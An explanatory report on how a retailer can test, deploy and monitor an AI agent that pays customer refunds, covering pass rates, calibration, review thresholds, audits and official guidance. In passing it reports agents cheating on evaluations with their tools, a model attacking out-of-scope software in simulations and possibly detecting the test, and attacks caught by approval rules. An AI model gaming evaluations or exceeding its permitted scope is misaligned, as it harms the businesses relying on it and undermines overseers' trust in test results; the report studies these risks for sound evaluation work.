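A high pass rate is still some evidence of how a model will do on untested work, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. It is also some evidence about safety. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, success rate has a correlation of 0.83 with the share of runs that contain no violation, and the least accurate agent broke a rule in a third of its runs. One likely reason for the correlation is that an agent that misunderstands a refund tends to pay the wrong amount, which counts as both a failure and a violation.

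Success rate correlates much more weakly with the score for how mild an agent's violations are. The correlation is only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 15 agents. A buyer can therefore use the pass rate to infer something about how often an agent breaks rules, but very little about how bad the violations are.

Stronger models do not always stay within their instructions more reliably. According to Help Net Security, AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed supply-chain attacks on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of simulated runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. However, Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation.

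The manager can reasonably use pass rates to make a shortlist, as long as the cutoff doesn't depend on small differences in score. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated their benchmark, rankings from different rounds correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, but models with similar scores often changed places. The top eight were within 3 points of each other. A shortlist of the top ten would have left out Muse Glimmer, the best performer in customer support. A cutoff of 70% would have kept it and excluded GPT-4.1 Nano, which was the worst.

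A pass rate is also a sensible starting estimate before the retailer has results of its own. The manager might count the vendor's 95% as 20 of her own runs, with 19 successes and one failure. If the agent then gets 30 of 40 test refunds right, her estimate is (30 + 19) / (40 + 20), or 82%. If it instead gets 150 of 200 right, the estimate is 169/220, or 77%. The weight of 20 is a judgement, and she should choose a smaller one if the benchmark's tasks differ a lot from her own.

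Low pass rates are easier to act on than high ones. If an agent often fails tasks no harder than the retailer's, and the grader is sound, the manager can reject it for unattended refunds without studying its rare failures. A small test can be enough to reject an agent. One with a true success rate of 95% would fail eight or more of 40 refunds in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests, so eight failures are strong evidence that the vendor's figure doesn't apply to her work. But 40 refunds without a severe failure would still be compatible with a severe failure rate of 7%.

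## Assembling the evidence for one workflow

Once an agent is on the retailer's shortlist, the manager needs results from her own refunds before she lets it pay anyone.

### Before the first run

First, the engineer records the model version, prompt, tools, permissions, retry rules and returns policy, and keeps them fixed. If he revises the prompt after seeing failures, he should use one set of claims for the revisions and keep a second set unseen for the final test. Otherwise the score will partly measure how well he fitted the prompt to the test.

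The manager then lists the ways a refund can go wrong and decides what she will accept. She does this before she sees any results, because it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards.

| Severity | Example | What she will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A confusing reply | One refund in 20 |
| Moderate | A refund that is wrong by $50 | As many as the cost calculation below allows |
| Severe | $400 to the wrong person, or a customer's address sent to a stranger | None in testing, plus limits in the harness |

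She also has to decide how to count handovers. Pan and colleagues treat a handover as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. But an agent that handed over every claim would then have a perfect score, so she should report justified handovers separately.

The test claims should come from the retailer's own records. A random sample of 240 refunds would contain about 200 plain refunds and 40 disputed ones. She adds another 60 disputed refunds and later reweights the results to match her traffic.

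Old records can contain the answer. A claim from March may now include the note "refunded in full", so the engineer has to restore each record to its state before the decision. Staff may also have decided some claims wrongly, so an experienced employee should write the answer key from the policy instead of copying the original decisions.

### Running the tests

The agent attempts each claim five times, each time with a fresh copy of the database and a different customer's wording. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends repeated tests in an environment close to the real one. It suggests checking whether the agent completes the task, follows the policy, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools in the right order.

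The harness records the agent's stated confidence before the payment and before anyone grades the run. An employee then checks a sample of the grader's passes and failures by hand. Someone should also search the transcripts for cheating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a transcript search tool for this purpose after finding that agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations.

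The last test before live work is the restoration drill, which should include a payment whose confirmation went missing.

### Working alongside staff

For a few weeks, the agent receives live claims and proposes a decision on each, but it can't pay or send anything. Staff settle the same claims without seeing its proposals, which might sway them. When the agent and staff disagree, a third person decides which decision was right.

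This trial uses current claims and courier data, so it can expose problems that don't appear in old records. It can't show how customers would respond to the agent's own questions, or what the agent would do if a real payment failed halfway.

The manager then widens the agent's permissions one task class at a time. Jarmak recommends this for coding agents and does not count evidence from one class of action toward another. At the retailer, the agent might first pay plain refunds that staff have approved, then pay those under $50 on its own, then pay all plain refunds up to the limit. Throughout, it only proposes decisions on disputed refunds, because a good record of handling refunds for cracked kettles is little evidence that it can judge claims about missing parcels.

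### Which refunds need a review

Suppose a review costs $6 and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs $50. If p is the chance that a refund is right, paying it without review costs (1 − p) × $50 on average. The manager should skip the review only if

(1 − p) × 50 < 6, so p > 0.88

In the earlier check of 100 refunds, 40 of the 50 with a stated confidence of 0.9 were right. At 80% accuracy, the expected loss is $10, so she should review them. If she relied on the stated confidence instead, she would calculate an expected loss of $5 and skip the review.

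Task class can improve the decision further. Of those 50 refunds, 40 were plain, with 36 right, and 10 were disputed, with 4 right.

| Rule for the 50 refunds | Reviews | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none, as the stated confidence suggests | 0 | 10 | $500 |
| Review all, as the observed 80% suggests | 50 | 0 | $300 |
| Review only the disputed refunds | 10 | 4 | $260 |

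The last rule is the cheapest on these figures, but it depends on a 90% success rate from only 40 plain refunds. The 95% interval is 77% to 96%, so the true rate could easily be below 88%. The trial alongside staff can provide more data at little extra cost. If 372 of 400 plain refunds at that confidence level turn out right, the interval narrows to 90% to 95%, and she can stop reviewing refunds like these.

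The other indicators can move the threshold or change what she does with the failures:

- If a daily check finds every wrong payment and staff recover 70% of them at a cost of $10 each, the average error costs $22 instead of $50. The threshold falls to 73%, and even the refunds with 80% success no longer need a review.
- If one error in 100 costs $5,000, the average error costs about $100, and the threshold rises to 94%. A test with ten errors would probably not reveal this, so she also needs a payment limit.
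- If the same kind of claim keeps failing, she can send it to staff.

Real reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 60% of them, a review prevents $30 of loss per error instead of $50, and the threshold falls to 80%. The manager can measure their catch rate by planting wrong refunds in the queue. IMDA warns that people who approve an agent's actions can tire of alerts or trust the agent too much. It recommends short, clear approval requests and regular audits of the reviewers' work.

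### What each indicator contributes

| Indicator | What it requires | What it supports | What it cannot show | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task class | Graded runs on the retailer's own claims, with enough in each class | Which classes to hand over | How much the failures cost | A new model, prompt, policy or kind of claim |
| Consistency | Several runs per claim, each from a fresh database | Whether failures recur on claims that staff can recognise | Whether the repeated result is right | A new model or harness |
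| Standard error of the score | Many different claims, with runs grouped by claim | Whether a gain between versions is real | Errors common to every run, such as a wrong answer key | A change in the variety of claims |
| Calibration of stated confidence | Reports from before the outcome, graded at every level | The corrected chance of success for the cost calculation | Which refunds will fail, if all the reports are alike | A new model, prompt or task mix |
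| Discrimination of stated confidence | The same reports, with enough failures to compare | Which refunds to check first | The actual chance of success | A new model, prompt or task mix |
| Severe failures | A policy check on every transcript, and many clean runs | An upper limit on their rate | Attacks and conditions absent from the test | A new tool or a wider permission |
| Recoverability | Drills with normal permissions | The cost of an uncaught error | How often errors happen | A new payment provider, backup routine or access rule |

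### Monitoring after launch

Suppose the agent now handles 1,000 refunds a week. It pays 600 plain refunds without review because its confidence in them is high. Staff review the other 400, and in one week they find 80 errors.

The manager learns nothing from the reviews about the other 600. If the retailer changes its gift-card rule and the agent confidently applies the old one, the mistaken refunds will go out unreviewed while the error rate among reviewed refunds stays the same. Complaints won't make up for the missing reviews, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain. The manager also can't use the reviewed refunds to update her correction for high-confidence reports, since the agent didn't report high confidence in any of them.

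The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unreviewed refunds. If staff check 60 of the 600 and find three errors, the best estimate is 30 errors among all 600. Adding the 80 from the reviewed group gives 110 errors in 1,000 refunds, a success rate of 89%. Counting only the 83 known errors gives a rate that is too high (92%) when divided among all 1,000 refunds and too low (82%) when divided among the 460 that staff checked.

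A program should choose the sample, because staff may avoid long cases or pick suspicious ones. The auditors shouldn't see the agent's confidence. If large refunds worry the manager most, she can audit a higher share of them and weight the results to correct for the difference.

At $6 each, 60 audits cost $360 a week. If 95% of the unreviewed refunds are right, skipping their reviews saves an average of $3.50 each, or $2,100 a week, so the audits use up about a sixth of the saving. The audits can also reveal a drop in the success rate. If the manager investigates whenever a week's audits find eight or more errors, she will have a false alarm in about one week in 100. If the success rate falls to 80%, she has a 93% chance of noticing in the first week.

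Some changes call for new measurements before any alarm sounds:

- A new model or prompt means rerunning the standard claims, checking calibration again and returning to staff approval until the results are in.
- After a change to a tool, the engineer retests the claims that use it and repeats the restoration drill if the tool moves money.
- A new returns policy requires a new answer key for the affected claims, since the old key would reward the old rule.
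- If the task mix shifts, the manager can reweight her existing results, but any new kind of claim needs its own test.

An agent can also change without any action by the retailer, for example by saving notes in its memory. Pan and colleagues treat every lasting update a system makes to itself as a new version that needs requalifying. Requalifying a refund agent that writes notes all day would be impractical, so the retailer could instead clear its memory between customers or have staff approve lasting notes.

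### What authorities recommend

US and Singaporean guidance recommends many of these steps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST states that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) gives similar advice on steps from designing a test to debugging it, and also covers only automated evaluations.

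NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what the retailer needs. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The organisation states its objectives, builds tests for its own setting, applies them and then questions the evidence. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

Guidance on monitoring is less developed. In March, NIST (2026) published a report based on three workshops and a literature review by CAISI. It lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and includes repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

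Singapore's framework is more specific about permissions. It suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, so a refund limit is compatible with it. For the launch, it recommends starting with experienced users, safer tools or lower-risk systems. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the May update drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies.

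### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides rare data on agents in use. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

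The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a whole job. A refund agent might read the order, check the policy, look up the delivery, pay the customer and send an email. Only the last two calls are hard to reverse, but every successful refund includes them. Software work, with its many small file edits, also made up nearly half of the calls.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and argues against rules that require approval for every action.

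That interpretation is plausible for software, where people can test code before they release it. But the data show how people supervise agents, not whether experienced users let fewer mistakes through. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in lighter rules. Watching the agent is a weaker safeguard for refunds, because a person may not have time to interrupt before the refund goes through.

### What tests have shown and what remains advice

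The evidence for individual steps is fairly good. The tests described earlier support repeated runs, corrected confidence reports, and idempotency keys when the payment system checks them. Random audits rely on ordinary sampling theory, so they work for agents as they do for invoices.

There is less evidence for approval rules. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to see where a rule based on reversibility would have asked for permission. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule based on reading and writing would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The reversibility rule would also have requested permission about 1.6 times per harmless run. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay can't show whether people would have refused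 the harmful ones. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the rule reduces real-world harm.

Gradual rollout and widening permissions by class are sensible recommendations, but they still lack a controlled test. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how GovTech, a Singapore government agency, introduced coding agents in phases so that it could monitor the risks at each step. The rollout shows that phasing is practical, but a single case can't show how many mistakes phasing prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar teams that introduced the same agent in different ways.

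### Is this too expensive for a small business?

The test described above has 300 claims and 1,500 runs. It would cost $3,000, not counting the engineer's time, if each run costs 20 cents, the answer key takes 50 hours at $30 an hour, and checking 200 runs by hand costs $6 per run.

The retailer saves $1,740 a week by skipping reviews, after paying for audits, so it recovers that sum in under two weeks. A shop with 50 refunds a month would save at most $175 a month by skipping reviews, even if the agent were right 95% of the time. It would need 17 months to recover the cost, and would probably have changed models by then.

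The objection therefore holds for the full test. The small shop should have a person approve every refund, which costs $300 a month. It should use the agent only if drafting and approval together cost less than doing the work by hand. The shop still needs a list of severe failures and a payment limit, but both take only an afternoon to set up.

Jarmak likewise advises readers to start with something smaller than her full catalogue of 193 practices, and she labels her suggested starting values as personal defaults, not measured effects. The shop can also collect its own evidence as it works. If the owner records whether each proposed refund was right before she corrects it, she will have 600 graded refunds after a year, with no selection bias because she checked them all.
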